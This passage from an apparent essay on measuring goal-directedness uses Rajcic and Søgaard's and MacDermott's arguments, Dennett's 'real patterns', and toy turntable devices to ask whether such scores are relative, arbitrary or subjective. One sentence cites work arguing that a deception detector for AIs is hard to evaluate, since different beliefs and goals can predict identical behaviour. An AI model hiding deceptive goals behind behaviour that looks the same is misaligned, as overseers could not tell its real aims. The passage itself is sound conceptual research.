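Rajcic and Søgaard's granularity argument is about what exactly a mouse's goal is. A mouse going after a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. Someone can always add another condition to a list that describes a goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell whether the mouse is pursuing the goal described by the shorter list or the longer one. They conclude that a score describes only a relation between the system and the framework used to model it.

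Experiments can answer some of these questions. An experimenter could replace the cheese with another food, or make it available only later, and see whether the mouse still approaches. A turntable's runs also show how specific its responses are. Device B responds identically to all eight commands in each half, so it distinguishes two goals, while Device D distinguishes 16.

MacDermott and colleagues found something similar in a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge. They widened the goal from one square to as many as four, and scored the best possible policy for each version. The score for the full goal fell as the goal became easier to reach. But when they searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. The measure can therefore distinguish a narrow goal from a broad one if they lead to different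 behaviour. However, the best-fitting goal was narrower than the goal they had used to calculate the policy, which supports Rajcic and Søgaard's doubt that behaviour reveals a system's "real" goal.

No finite set of tests can cover every condition that someone might add. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly argues that different combinations of beliefs and goals may predict the same behaviour in every situation of interest, and that there may be no fact about which combination is correct. The problem is worse for language models than for animals, whose basic drives are easier to guess. Even so, it is a fact that Device B responds identically to commands 0 and 4, however many other distinctions are untested.

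Looking inside the system doesn't remove the problem. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that networks don't encode goals, because the classifiers may have been unsuited to reading raw weights. Running a network on examples of both tasks would probably have identified its task. Arghal and colleagues, who cite Rajcic and Søgaard's objections, combine probes with behavioural tests, partly because an agent may have a goal but lack the ability to achieve it. But they too had to decide what their probes should predict.

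The practical disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Rajcic and Søgaard accept goal-directedness measures as useful tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends heavily on the choice of variables, and treat it as the evidence those variables provide about goal-directedness. For example, any deterministic policy can get the highest score for pursuing its own actions, so they think scoring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little. Neither side can appeal to an agreed definition of "goal", and *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists a precise definition that researchers could use for measurement as something the field needs.

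### Patterns that different observers can use

Both sides of this debate draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, on Dennett's criterion, the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system is at least good evidence that it is an agent. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about the system's nature, and warns that people may ascribe intentions because of their own habits of interpretation.

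Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) offers a middle position. He argued that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Two people may see different patterns in the same data, one pattern simpler but with more exceptions, and both may make money by betting on their predictions. Dennett thought there need not be any further fact about which pattern is right.

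Maya's and Tom's readings of Device A fit this account well. Storing the commands without using any pattern takes 800 bits. Using Maya's exact positions saves about 600 of those bits, and using Tom's halves saves about 175, minus a few bits to state the rule in each case. Tom's pattern is weaker than Maya's, but it is real. With a broken turntable that stops at random, neither would save anything in the long run.

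This makes it a factual question whether a pattern exists, but observers can still choose which pattern to use. Not every real pattern is a case of pursuing a goal. Device C never obeys a command, yet its exact stopping positions save all 800 bits, as does a copy of the command dial.

### Relative, arbitrary and subjective

The debate often runs together three different claims about a score:

- It is relative if its value depends on the description.
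- It is arbitrary if there is no good reason to choose one description over another.
- It is subjective if its value depends on someone's opinion or feelings.

A ship's longitude is relative to the meridian through Greenwich. Greenwich was chosen largely by convention, and another city would have done as well, but a captain who gets the longitude wrong may still hit a rock. A car's speed is also relative, and the police have a good reason to measure it against the road instead of the next car. Longitude and speed are not subjective in the way that taste in soup is.

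Goal-tracking scores are clearly relative to a frame, but much of the debate claims more than that. Abel and colleagues go from calling the commitments in a frame "relative" to calling them "arbitrary". Kagan and colleagues assume that a property relative to a frame can't be an objective feature of a system, although a car's speed relative to the road is a fact about the car and the road. Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion is correct if "objective" means "the same under every description", but not if it means "independent of anyone's opinion".

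A score is less arbitrary when there is a good reason for choosing the description it is based on. Someone who needs a part on the correct side of a wall has a good reason to divide the turntable at the wall. Without a wall, where the halves start is arbitrary, even though it affects Device B's score. Tests such as informational closure and semantic information can rule out some descriptions, but they usually leave several.

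People's purposes do affect which description they choose. A manufacturer who sells Device B might report halves because that makes it look better than Device A. The choice would be self-serving, but the score of 1 bit would still be correct. Jaynes made a similar point about entropy, remarking that how many fish someone can catch is an objective fact even though it depends on how much they know about fish.

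### Where the comparison with velocity fails

Scarantino compared information to a car's velocity, and Jaynes likewise thought relativity theory should have taught scientists to consider what observers can see and know. The velocity comparison shows that a quantity can be relative without being subjective, but it is misleading in another way.

Velocities convert from one frame to another by a general rule. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, the passenger moves at 31 metres per second relative to the ground. (A more complicated rule applies near the speed of light.) The calculation requires only the passenger's velocity in the train and the train's velocity, so it works equally well for a dog or a rolling suitcase.

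No such rule exists for goal-tracking scores, as three devices are enough to prove:

| Device | Score with exact positions | Score with halves |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| E | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| D | 4 bits | 1 bit |

No formula can convert a device's score with exact positions into its score with halves, because devices B and E have the same score with exact positions but different scores with halves. No formula works in the other direction either, because devices B and D have the same score with halves but different scores with exact positions. The data-processing inequality guarantees only that a device's score with halves is no higher than its score with exact positions.

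The difference between two devices' scores also depends on the description. Device A scores 2 bits higher than Device B with exact positions but 0.125 bits lower with halves. By contrast, if one passenger walks 1 metre per second faster than another, the gap is the same measured from the train or from the ground (at everyday speeds). Some comparisons avoid the problem. Renaming positions leaves scores unchanged, and when Blackwell's order ranks two devices, the ranking holds for every distribution of goals, but most pairs of devices can't be ranked this way.

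Entropy is a closer comparison. The entropy of argon as twentieth-century physicists would calculate it isn't enough to work out the entropy for an experiment with Whifnium. That calculation also requires knowing how much A1 and A2 the container held, and where. Similarly, the score for one partition of the turntable's positions isn't enough to work out the score for another. But anyone can calculate the score for every partition from a table of how often the turntable stops at each position after each command, together with the frequency of each command.

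The score depends on how often the user gives each command, while the table of response probabilities records how the turntable responds. The table therefore describes the device itself better than the score does, but it also depends on which variables the tester records and at what resolution. For the version of Device A that overshoots only under a heavy load, recording the load changes the table's probabilities of one half to 0 and 1. A tester can't avoid this choice by recording everything, because the complete microscopic state identifies the command whatever the turntable does.
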